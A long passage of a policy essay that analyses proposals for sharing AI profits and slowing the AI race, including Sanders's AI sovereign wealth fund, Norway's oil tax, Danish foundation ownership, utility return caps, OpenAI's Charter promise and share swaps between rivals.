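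A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations, and only the AI company would then owe the tax. Google's AI research would lose the search advertising income that now pays for it. The separated company could share directors and officers only with other covered AI companies. Read literally, this rule would force Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, off Anthropic's board and require OpenAI and its Foundation to stop sharing directors.

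The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a tax of this kind in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* before Sanders took it up. They argue that taxes need not be in cash, and point out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect one in oyster shells. It is unclear whether the same reasoning covers a tax that takes half of a company.

Sanders compares the fund to Alaska's and Norway's, which save oil money. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute replies that those governments already owned or controlled the oil (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). The bill declares AI "a public resource" to try to establish a similar claim, so the comparison works only for people who already accept that training data gives the public a claim on the companies.

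### Who would cast the votes

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The president would pick its seven members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. One member would represent labour and another public safety or national security. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* from Sanders's office, one member would have expertise in AI safety, but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former AI executive could therefore qualify after the required two years away from the industry.

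The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it elected could put these goals ahead of profit without risking a shareholder lawsuit. They would have more freedom than OpenAI's directors, who under the company's settlement with California and Delaware set profit aside only in decisions about safety and security.

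It is less clear how much power half the votes would bring. Sanders promised "equal representation" on each board in his article, but under the bill the commission must elect as many directors as its shares allow. If the private shareholders were scattered and left a fifth of their votes unused, the fund would have 50 of every 90 votes cast and could choose the whole board.

If a single owner held the other half, neither it nor the fund could outvote the other. This would happen at OpenAI, where the fund would get half of the Class N shares that now let the Foundation alone appoint the directors. At Anthropic, the fund would get half of the trust's special stock and half of the founders' stock. So the bill would weaken the Foundation and the trust, which already have some power to restrain AI companies, along with the founders and investors it is aimed at.

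Even if the commission firmly controlled the board, it would not make the company's ordinary decisions. Executives usually decide when to train or release a model, and two of OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT from screenshots.

### The yearly payment

The fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's share prices, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Congress could spend 5 percent of that, or $350 billion, each year, at first on direct payments and later also on health care, education and housing. That is about $1,023 for each American, compared with about $7 from a 5 percent stake in OpenAI.

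Finding the cash would be difficult. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its stock. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the public to receive $350 billion. That $700 billion is about as much as financiers plan to put into the AI industry this year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Dustin Guastella. If the companies paid out 1 percent of their value, which is closer to what large American companies usually pay, each person would get about $205.

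A commission that insisted on the full dividend would slow the race, because the companies would have much less to spend on chips. But the commission would have a reason to let them grow first and pay later.

### The argument among socialists

Many of the plan's supporters on the left want Sanders to go further. Guastella and Ben Burgis call for nationalizing AI companies, according to Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026). Guastella fears that AI is a bubble, and argues that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should own it afterwards. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict their products will destroy a large share of jobs can hardly complain that it is unfair to nationalize part of their companies.

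Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* objects that investors fund AI to save on wages. Workers' knowledge and skill give them bargaining power, which they lose when an employer can buy the same knowledge more cheaply from a machine. Nationalizing AI would not change that, so the article calls for a socialist movement against AI. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* argues more generally that socialists have wrongly treated technology as a neutral instrument that serves whichever class controls it.

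This explains well why many employers buy AI, but it doesn't settle what a different owner would do. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up* lists voting rights among the plan's main purposes, because they would let the government steer companies' decisions. Sanders said that the fund's directors could try to stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. The directors would face a conflict, though, because the public's dividends would come partly from what employers saved on wages.

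Evan Blake, writing for the World Socialist Web Site, rejects the fund, which he sees as a framework for a future bailout. He wants to expropriate the companies and run them as public utilities under workers' control. The bill, which came out after he wrote, addresses part of his case. It forbids the commission to use the fund's money to rescue AI companies, and it lets the public's directors act against shareholders' interests. But a later Congress could pay for a rescue with other money, and public ownership of half the industry would give it a strong reason to do so.

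Workers' control wouldn't necessarily slow the race either, at least if the workers were the companies' own. In November 2023, for example, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the directors dismissed Altman. But Blake means control by the working class as a whole, and *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* doesn't start from what engineers want either. It proposes identifying whom AI affects and how deeply, then giving those people a real say in decisions. Workers whose jobs are at risk would be among the first to get one.

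Other critics on the left object that the plan is limited to one country. Cecilia Rikap, whose view the same Jacobin article describes, calls it a "nationalist trap" that would wrong the rest of the world, whose data also went into the models. In *Nationalization*, published by the Communist Party USA, the former union organizer John Case (2026) wants to internationalize both AI and the energy supply it needs. Rikap's objection exposes a real inconsistency, because Sanders says that the wealth from AI must benefit humanity, but his fund would pay only people in the United States, about 4 percent of the world's population.

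The economist Dean Baker, in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, raises the more immediate worry that the plan would give President Trump more power over private companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the bill protects the fund from political pressure through a bipartisan commission modelled on the Federal Reserve. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But members of the Federal Trade Commission had the same statutory protection when Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025.

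Bearer-Friend and Polcz are more convincing when they compare the plan with its most likely alternative, a private bargain between Trump and Altman. They expect such a bargain to produce nonvoting stock, or a share of revenue that any later administration could give up. The bill, by contrast, would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter.

The labour writer Hamilton Nolan argues in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* that a fund would teach American voters to think as investors, who profit when AI companies automate jobs or build "ever more superintelligent" systems. The sums look too small to have that effect on most workers. If AI shares rose by 10 percent, the full yearly payment would rise by about $102, which would not make up for a lost job. But retired people have no job to lose, and a company fighting a safety rule could tell every voter how many dollars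 the rule would cost them.

### Taxes, public models and purpose trusts

Nolan would rather tax AI companies heavily and regulate what they do. Baker would have every company, in any industry, pay its corporate tax in non-voting shares, so a 25 percent tax would give the government a quarter of the stock. Companies would find this hard to evade, because the government would receive a quarter of whatever the shareholders got. It also wouldn't slow companies down, because it would be almost a pure flat levy and the government would have no say in their decisions. Baker also wants stronger antitrust enforcement and open competition from Chinese AI. Both would probably cut prices, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, additional close rivals make a race more dangerous.

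Schneier on Security prefers taxes on AI's energy use. Unlike a levy on profit, an energy tax makes each additional training run more expensive, so it can change a company's plans, though the effect would probably be small. Case cites an estimate that a 200-megawatt data centre costs $8.2 billion. If it lasts five years and electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour, the building and equipment cost $1.64 billion a year and the power about $105 million. A tax that doubled the price of electricity would raise the total by 6 percent.

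The same article, by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, recommends that governments also build their own AI models. Private companies would then have to match a public alternative to win customers, as private insurers would if they competed with public health insurance. Sanders and Schneier cite Apertus, the Swiss model, but concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be an advantage, because a public model some way behind the frontier puts pressure on companies to be open and respect copyright and gives the leaders little reason to hurry, although it gives the public no way to stop them.

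Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* doubts that a government stake would serve the public while the very rich have so much political power. It suggests purpose trusts, which hold property to carry out a stated aim rather than to enrich particular people. Different trusts could pursue different priorities. Anthropic's trust is already a purpose trust, although it has no claim on profits. If trusts owned whole companies, those companies would no longer face pressure from investors. They might still race, because a trust that believed strongly in its purpose could be very unwilling to let a trust with a different purpose win.

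Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan proposed something closer to direct control. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) would make every leading AI developer a public benefit corporation and put "50%+1" of its board under democratic control. The law requires little of public benefit corporations, so the board seats would matter much more than the change in corporate status. A government could in principle take the seats without taking stock, which would leave it with no financial interest in the share price.

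### Whether companies would race under a common owner

If the Sanders fund collected its half of the profits but left business decisions to executives, it would work much like a flat tax on profits and wouldn't change which plan was most profitable for a company.

The rule on new shares is an exception. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and raises $100 billion from new investors. It must give the fund as many new shares as it sells. The company is then worth $1,100 billion, of which the fund owns $550 billion, the new investors $100 billion and the earlier private shareholders $450 billion, $50 billion less than before. The earlier shareholders break even only if the company turns the $100 billion it raised into $200 billion of value.

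On these terms, Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 would have cost its earlier private shareholders about $58 billion. The rule probably exists to keep the fund's half from shrinking, but it could slow spending more than the original tax would. It would most affect companies that pay for chips and staff by issuing new stock. A company could avoid it by borrowing or spending its own profits, and foreign rivals would not face it.

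The fund's votes could have a larger effect, because a fund that owned half of every American developer would lose little if one overtook another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a runner-up with an enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of only 0.4. If the runner-up's board gave equal weight to its private shareholders and to the fund, and the fund had no preference about which company won, the runner-up's enmity would fall to 0.25 and the leader's safety would rise to 0.8. In the same race, a donation of the size in O'Keefe and colleagues' Windfall Clause example raised safety to about 0.43.

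But the bill's own rules remove most of this advantage. It requires the commission to promote fair competition, and forbids it to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. Voting to delay new models at both OpenAI and Anthropic could well break that rule. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the fund's directors at every company would have the same goals. It warns that this would reduce competition and slow innovation, which people worried about an AI race would see as a reason to support the bill.

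### Whether a state would want to win

Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and there is some evidence that it would use that power. In a June speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026), he cited a poll in which 63 percent of Americans supported a national moratorium of at least a year on new AI data centres. But politicians would choose the commissioners, and governments have their own reasons to race. The United States started its atomic bomb project, which was state-run and had no shareholders, because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The project continued even after the Allies had evidence, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

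Case warns that nationalizing AI could reinforce competition between countries. The race model shows how this might happen. Suppose a Chinese developer is 0.4 behind the American leader and has an enmity of 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.8 without being overtaken, so Chinese competition does not undo the gain from common ownership at home. But a victory for a company half owned by the US government might look much worse from Beijing than a victory for a private one. If the Chinese developer came to see such a victory as no better than a disaster, its enmity would rise to 1 and the leader's safety would fall back to 0.4.

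The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the industry, calls the idea of a race with China a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. Blake thinks public ownership would tie the companies more closely to the military and bring the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies into their boardrooms. He points to an executive order Trump signed the day after Sanders's article appeared, which committed the government to working with industry so that the best technology "is deployed rapidly" against threats to the country.

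The same order gave the government early access to the most powerful models to check them for security risks, and Sanders approved of it. Later that month, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. So the government that wants to deploy AI quickly can also hold it back, and it did so without owning any of OpenAI.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders has never relied on ownership alone to slow AI. In March 2026, three months before he proposed the fund, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. The halt would last until the government reviewed AI products before their release, workers shared in the gains, and data centres no longer raised electricity prices or harmed communities and the environment.

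On 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, Sanders went further. He and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

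The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of disempowering humanity, according to the summary by Sanders and Casar. The bill, which has not become law, would also direct the government to seek international agreements to the same effect.

Sanders also wants the fund for the sake of jobs and income, so the ban doesn't show that he has lost faith in it. But a ban would add little within the United States if half the votes at every large AI company could reliably stop superintelligence. The fund would leave gaps because its commissioners would change with the politics of the day, and it would own no part of foreign developers or of start-ups with less than $200 million in AI sales. In 2024, Ilya Sutskever founded a start-up that planned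 to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

A ban closes some of these gaps because it applies regardless of who owns the company or how small its sales are. But it could also reduce the fund's value, because the $7 trillion estimate relies on share prices that partly reflect investors' hopes for far more capable AI. If a ban cut those prices in half, the full yearly payment would fall from $1,023 to about $512 a person. Congress would probably find it easier to pass the ban before Americans began receiving the money.

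## Profit limits and public-interest owners in other industries

AI developers have had profit caps and charitable owners for only a few years, too short a time to show how such arrangements affect an industry. Other industries have longer records. Norway has taxed oil profits at 78 percent since 1992, charitable foundations have controlled some large Danish companies for over a century, and American regulators have limited electricity companies' returns for about as long.

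### Norway's tax on oil

Oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary company tax of 22 percent and then a special tax of 71.8 percent on what remains, so they keep 22 kroner of every extra 100 kroner of profit. The combined rate has stayed the same for more than three decades, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Norway upstream fiscal summary*. The tax is meant to be neutral, so that any project that is profitable before tax is also profitable after it, according to *The petroleum tax system*, a page on the official Norwegian website Norskpetroleum.

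The state comes close to this by bearing the same share of costs as it takes of income. Since 2022, companies have deducted their investments from the special tax immediately. If a company makes a loss, the state refunds the special-tax value of that loss the following year.

Suppose a company spends 100 million kroner on an exploration well that has a 25 percent chance of finding oil worth 500 million after all other costs. The table shows its profit or loss in millions of kroner.

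| Arrangement | Oil found | Nothing found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 400 | −100 | 25 |
| 78 percent tax, losses refunded | 88 | −22 | 5.5 |
| 78 percent tax, losses not refunded | 88 | −100 | −53 |

With refunds, the company risks only 22 million of its own money and expects to gain 5.5 million. This 25 percent return is the same as without the tax, so the company drills. Without refunds, the same tax rate would make the well a very bad investment. The real rules are a little less generous than those in the second row, because companies write off investments against the ordinary company tax over six years and can only carry those losses forward.

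Norway's tax therefore works much like a flat levy on profit. The Windfall Clause, by contrast, would refund nothing to a developer that spent billions and failed. At similar rates, it would do much more than Norway's tax to discourage projects that are unlikely to succeed.

Oil companies were still objecting to the tax in 2003. According to World Oil's *International politics*, they argued that returns of 15 to 18 percent a year after tax were too low to attract much investment, and asked Norway to cut the combined rate to 53 percent. Norway kept the rate but began refunding the tax value of exploration costs in 2005. In 2009 companies began 65 exploration wells, a record at the time. Oil was also about twice as expensive as in 2003, so the refunds don't explain all of the increase. But an analyst quoted in Oilfield Technology's *Capex cuts on flagship projects affirm Norwegian gov tax stability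 plans* thought that refunding up to 78 percent of the cost of dry wells strongly encouraged exploration, even after Britain cut its top rate on newer fields from 62 to 50 percent.

How a profit tax treats costs can matter more than its rate. In June 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand for oil, Norway's parliament temporarily let oil companies deduct 124 kroner from the special tax base for every 100 they invested. At the rates then in force, and ignoring the delay in the ordinary deduction, the state bore about 91 kroner of every 100 invested but took only 78 of every 100 earned. A project that lost money before tax could therefore be profitable after tax. *Oil and Gas in Norway*, a law firm's guide, credits these terms with the large number of development plans that companies submitted by the end of 2022. The government came to think that the extra deductions it had long allowed could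 reward investments that were bad for society, according to International Tax Review's *Norway proposes cash flow tax on petroleum*.

### The state as an owner of oil

Norway also owns part of the industry. The state holds direct stakes in many oil and gas fields, and it pays its share of the costs and receives its share of the income. If it held 30 percent of a field, private companies would bear about 15 percent of the costs after tax relief and keep about 15 percent of the income after tax. The state also owns 67 percent of Equinor, the largest producer, whose shares all carry equal votes, according to Equinor's *Our shareholders*.

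The Equinor shares bring in much less than the taxes. Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues* estimates the state's net petroleum income in 2025 at 656 billion kroner, including 373 billion from taxes on profits, 239 billion from direct holdings in the fields and 35 billion, or about 5 percent, from Equinor's dividends. Sanders cites Norway's fund as a model for one that would hold AI companies' stock, but Norway built its fund mainly from taxes on profits and its direct holdings in the fields.

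The Norwegian state holds two-thirds of the votes in Equinor, enough to elect directors who want the company to produce less oil. It hasn't done so because it wants production to create as much value for Norwegian society as possible. A public owner with that aim has little reason to hold a company back, and the tax relief of 2020 suggests that it may even step in to keep investment going. But many governments supported struggling industries during the pandemic, including industries in which they owned nothing, so the relief may not have depended on state ownership.

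Norway's oil industry differs from AI mainly in its licences. Norway awards the right to explore particular areas in regular rounds, so no rival can take the oil by drilling faster, and a company that fails to get one area can apply for another. AI developers have no such protection from each other. They are more like the landowners in East Texas around 1930 who drilled into the same underground reservoir from neighbouring plots. Each landowner owned whatever came up their own well, so they all pumped as fast as they could. A flat tax on profits wouldn't have slowed them down, because anyone who waited would still have lost oil to the neighbours.

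Norway can also use licences to slow exploration without changing the tax. The Socialist Left Party, whose votes the government needed to pass its budgets, got the government to cancel a licensing round planned for 2022 and then to postpone the round until 2025. The closest equivalent for AI would be a permit to train a large model, which a government could withhold whatever tax it charged.

Another difference is that oil fields can't move. A neutral tax leaves a project's rate of return unchanged but reduces how much the company earns. If a company had one drilling crew and equally good prospects in Norway and in a country with a 50 percent tax, it would send the crew to the other country, because it would keep 50 of every 100 kroner of profit there and 22 in Norway. AI companies have a limited number of chips and researchers, which are much easier to move than an oil field.

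### Novo Nordisk and its foundation

Denmark has the most experience with companies controlled by charitable foundations. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) reports that such companies account for about 5 percent of Danish employment and half of the country's research and development. The best known is Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's capital and about 77 percent of its votes through an investment company. The OpenAI Foundation similarly combines a minority stake with control of the board.

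In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground in weight-loss drugs to the American company Eli Lilly. Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup* reported that a new chief executive took over that August to revive Wegovy's sales. The directors then proposed adding a few members to the board while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that the two sides had failed to agree and that it would call a shareholders' meeting. The directors cited the foundation's majority of the votes, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). Novo Nordisk reported that the chair and six other directors stepped down on 14 November and that the meeting elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. Sørensen already chaired the foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016.

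A charity can exercise real control over a company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the shareholder-elected members of Novo Nordisk's board in less than four weeks, while OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 but could not prevent his return. Part of the reason for the difference is that much of Novo Nordisk's value lies in patents and factories, which stay with the company if the staff leave.

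But the foundation used its power after the company had fallen behind a rival, and it wanted bigger changes than the directors did. Ordinary investors might well have demanded the same thing. The foundation's grants depend largely on the company's success, so it has a strong reason to want Novo Nordisk to beat its rivals. The case does not support the idea that a charitable owner makes a company compete less hard.

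### What studies of foundation ownership find

Most of the research comes from Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his co-authors. Foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, have helped fund some of it, which is a reason to be cautious about the more flattering results.

The clearest finding is that foundation-owned companies borrow less. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. After adjustment for size, industry and profitability, the share of assets funded by owners' money was 11 percentage points higher in the foundation-owned companies. The gap with family-owned companies alone was 6 points.

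The evidence that foundation-owned companies have a longer time horizon is weaker. On an index from 0 to 1 that combines measures of investment, employment and finance, they averaged 0.48 and the other companies 0.46. The difference was clearest in finance, and there was no significant difference in employment. Foundation-owned companies had a 30 percent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10 percent for the rest. But founders usually give foundations companies that are already established, so some of that advantage existed before the foundations took over.

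Foundation-owned companies also replaced their managers less often than other companies in normal times, but the difference disappeared after a year of losses. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that foundation boards react quickly to poor results, as Novo Nordisk's foundation did. Among large companies, however, foundation-owned companies' stronger reaction to losses wasn't statistically significant.

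Foundation-owned companies tend to grow more slowly than other companies. A study of all foundation-owned companies in Denmark, reviewed by Thomsen, found that they grew by 4.8 percent a year from 2000 to 2012, while other companies grew by 6.7 percent. Over twelve years, those rates compound to about 76 percent and 118 percent. *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (Thomsen and Hansmann, 2013) compared Nordic companies matched by size and industry, and also found that foundation-owned companies had slower growth, lower risk and similar profitability.

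This result is the most relevant to a race, but its cause may not apply to AI. Foundations want to keep control, so they avoid issuing shares that would dilute their votes and are reluctant to borrow for acquisitions. The special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic remove that constraint. Some Danish foundations used two classes of shares for a similar purpose, but Thomsen notes that large investors have since refused to buy new shares with weaker voting rights. AI investors have been much more willing to accept such terms.

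Studies disagree about how profitable foundation-owned companies are, partly because they look at different companies. In the study of all Danish foundation-owned companies, small ones had a lower return on assets than other small companies, while large ones had a higher return than other large companies. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) uses data on 296 listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020 and compares foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies' return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher, and their annual spending on buildings and equipment, as a share of assets, was 1.1 percentage points higher.

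Foundation-owned companies may be highly profitable for reasons other than their ownership. Founders with strong businesses are more likely to hand them to a foundation, and a company short of capital may look profitable because it pursues only its best projects. Comparing companies before and after they change owners gives more convincing evidence. One Danish study of this kind, also reviewed by Thomsen, compared companies that moved to foundation ownership with similar ones that did not, and found no significant effect on performance. The kind of company that chose foundation ownership may have mattered more than the change itself.

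Foundation ownership does not guarantee caution either. Norwegian savings banks without owners lent more conservatively than commercial banks and came through the banking crisis of 1988 to 1992 in better shape. In Denmark, by contrast, the law turned a group of nonprofit savings banks into ordinary banks controlled by foundations. Some of them took excessive risks and failed in the crisis of 2008, and Thomsen and Hansmann report that critics partly blamed their owners for doing too little.

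California's settlement with OpenAI requires more separation between the Foundation's board and the company's, which might lead the Foundation's directors to press harder for growth unless they have their own staff and information about safety. Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* studied 121 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better financially when their foundations were more separate from them, for example because few people sat on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen think this distance makes a foundation's directors look at the company much as profit-seeking outside owners would.

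Danish foundations' charters usually put the survival of the companies they own first, while the OpenAI Foundation's mission could in principle require it to let its company fall behind. The drug industry is also a poor model for an AI race. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new drug, so the owner's caution matters less. Novo Nordisk can also come second to Eli Lilly and still make a great deal of money.

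### Regulated returns and the reward for spending

Electricity companies have operated under a limit on returns that more closely resembles a profit cap. An American utility often has a monopoly in its area, and a state regulator sets prices that let it recover its costs and earn an approved rate of return on its power lines, buildings and other capital.

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that such a limit can reward a company for using too much capital. If the capital is worth K, the regulator allows a return of s, and investors require only r, the company's profit beyond what investors require is

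(s − r)K.

Whenever the regulator allows a higher return than investors require, the company can increase its excess profit by investing more capital. For example, a utility might have the choice of hiring contractors for $50 million a year or doing the same work with equipment that costs $1 billion. If investors require a 6 percent return, the equipment costs $60 million a year, ignoring wear and tear, so the contractors are cheaper. But if the regulator allows 8 percent, the utility can charge customers $80 million a year for the equipment, which leaves shareholders $20 million better off. It can only pass on the cost of the contractors, so it has a reason to choose the equipment even though it is more expensive.

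Researchers have had trouble establishing how much this happens. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, compared power plants and concluded that the evidence strongly confirmed the effect. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) lists three other studies from the 1970s that also found overuse of capital. But *Has the Averch-Johnson Effect Been Empirically Verified?*, which Caltech posted online in 2017, critiques three early studies. It modified the method of one and found no bias towards capital.

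The best recent evidence comes from *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025), which used four decades of regulators' decisions about American electricity and gas companies. It estimated that, over the past three decades, regulators had approved returns on shareholders' money one to five percentage points higher than investors required. Within each utility, an extra percentage point in this gap was associated with 3 to 4 percent more capital, which the paper's 2026 version lowers slightly to 2 to 4 percent. For a utility with $10 billion of equipment, the newer estimate amounts to an extra $200 million to $400 million.

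Excess returns cost customers an estimated total of about $7 billion a year. Most of this came from the high returns themselves, and only a modest part from the extra equipment companies bought. The Averch-Johnson effect therefore seems to be real but fairly small, at least where regulators examine spending before they approve it.

### Whether a profit cap could reward spending on AI

A cap stated as a multiple of the money invested, as OpenAI's was, could have a similar effect at an AI company, though this is an inference rather than a finding. Each extra dollar invested raises the limit by that multiple, so if the company is likely enough to be worth more than the limit, investors gain from putting in another dollar even if the company wastes it.

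For example, suppose a company is certain to be worth $1,000 billion, and investors have put in $50 billion with a cap of seven times their investment. They will receive $350 billion and the nonprofit $650 billion. If they put in another $10 billion on the same terms, and the company spends it on chips that add only $5 billion to its value, the investors' limit rises to $420 billion. Their net gain is $60 billion, and the nonprofit loses $65 billion. The company has wasted $5 billion, but every capped investor who put in new money is better off.

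At a utility, this kind of waste means building too many power lines. At an AI company, it would probably mean buying more computing power, which the company also needs to race its rivals. A cap set as a multiple of the investment gives investors another reason to hurry, because it limits their total return and not their annual return. An investor who gets seven times the money back after five years earns about 48 percent a year, but after fifteen years only about 14 percent. OpenAI later agreed to raise its cap every year, which weakened this incentive.

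The effect was probably small at OpenAI. A utility with a monopoly can charge its customers for unnecessary equipment, whereas an AI company that wastes money may lose customers to a rival and never reach its cap. The nonprofit's board could also refuse new investments on such generous terms, much as a regulator can refuse to let a utility recover the cost of an unnecessary power line. Google and Anthropic spent heavily on computing without any cap, so a cap isn't needed to explain OpenAI's spending.

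A cap could avoid the problem by limiting the total payout to all investors to a fixed sum, however much they put in. But once the company's expected value was well above that sum, any money paid to new investors would come out of earlier investors' share. The company would then struggle to raise money for more chips, which might slow it down far more than the cap's effect on its profits would.

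## Sharing offered in exchange for not racing

Taxes, donations and charitable owners distribute the gains from AI after a company has made them. A few proposals would instead offer a developer or country a share of the gains in exchange for slowing down, joining a rival or staying out of the race.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded project got close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it, without asking for anything in return. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

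OpenAI's help to a leading company could matter more than its withdrawal from the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, suppose a careful leader is 0.1 ahead of both OpenAI and Google, and every company has an enmity of 0.5. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If OpenAI only drops out, the safety level stays the same because Google is still 0.1 behind. But if OpenAI also lends the leader its researchers and computers, and these add 0.2 to the leader's capability, the lead over Google grows to 0.3 and the safety level rises to 0.6.

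Outsiders would struggle to hold OpenAI to the promise. OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and nobody can measure a rival's chance of building AGI within two years. The rival has no contract with OpenAI, so it probably couldn't sue for help it didn't get. The Foundation's directors could order the company to step aside, and a state attorney general could sue them if they neglected the mission. But the Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocating safety isn't enough, and directors who wanted to keep competing could cite that. Directors who ordered the company to step aside would also be asking shareholders to give up, without compensation, much of the value of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

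It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and the attorneys general had the new company adopt the Charter's principles in 2025. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise and the profit cap as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome, but the cap no longer exists. Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*. He wrote that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which would let every company stay in the race.

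Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That is a reasonable guess about its intentions, but Altman neither mentioned the Charter nor withdrew it. The omission is awkward because he promised to be transparent about how and why OpenAI's principles change. In November 2026, he and Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which is far from a promise to stop competing. They wrote that, commercially, competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

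At least one writer has argued that Anthropic already meets the condition in OpenAI's Charter. According to Feedbagel's essay summary, *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, Anthropic's methods and culture make it the kind of project the Charter describes, so OpenAI should give up the race to it.

The two-year trigger now looks easy to satisfy. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported that OpenAI's leaders invoked the arrival of AGI when they released Astra in September 2026. If AGI is that near, a rival with comparable models surely has a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. But the promise applies only if the other project gets close first, and OpenAI could answer that it is ahead.

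It could also deny that Anthropic is careful enough. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned that month, said neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problem well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

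### Giving rivals a share in each other

A company would find it easier to let a rival win if it got something for losing. Suppose two companies compete for a market in which the winner will be worth 100 and the loser nothing. If the owners of each company swap a quarter of their shares for a quarter of the other's, winning pays them 75 and losing pays them 25, so the gap falls from 100 to 50. (If the companies held the shares themselves, the gap would be 60, because the winner would own part of the loser's stake.) As a fraction of the prize, when each side holds a share c of the other, the gap is

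(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c.

If N companies each hold a share c of every other, the gap is 1 − Nc. Three companies that each held a quarter of each of the other two would cut the gap to 0.25.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safer when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. As in Tan's model, paying the loser narrows that gap more than donating the same amount. In the earlier case of two selfish companies that also value avoiding a disaster, giving a quarter of the winner's profits to the loser raises the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.70, while giving half to charity raises it to 0.60.

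The difficulty is agreeing on the shares. Without a swap, a company with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 80 percent of the winnings on average. If it and its rival each promise the other a quarter of their winnings, its expected share falls to 65 percent, while its rival's rises from 20 to 35 percent. Unless the leader is very worried about a disaster, it will want better terms.

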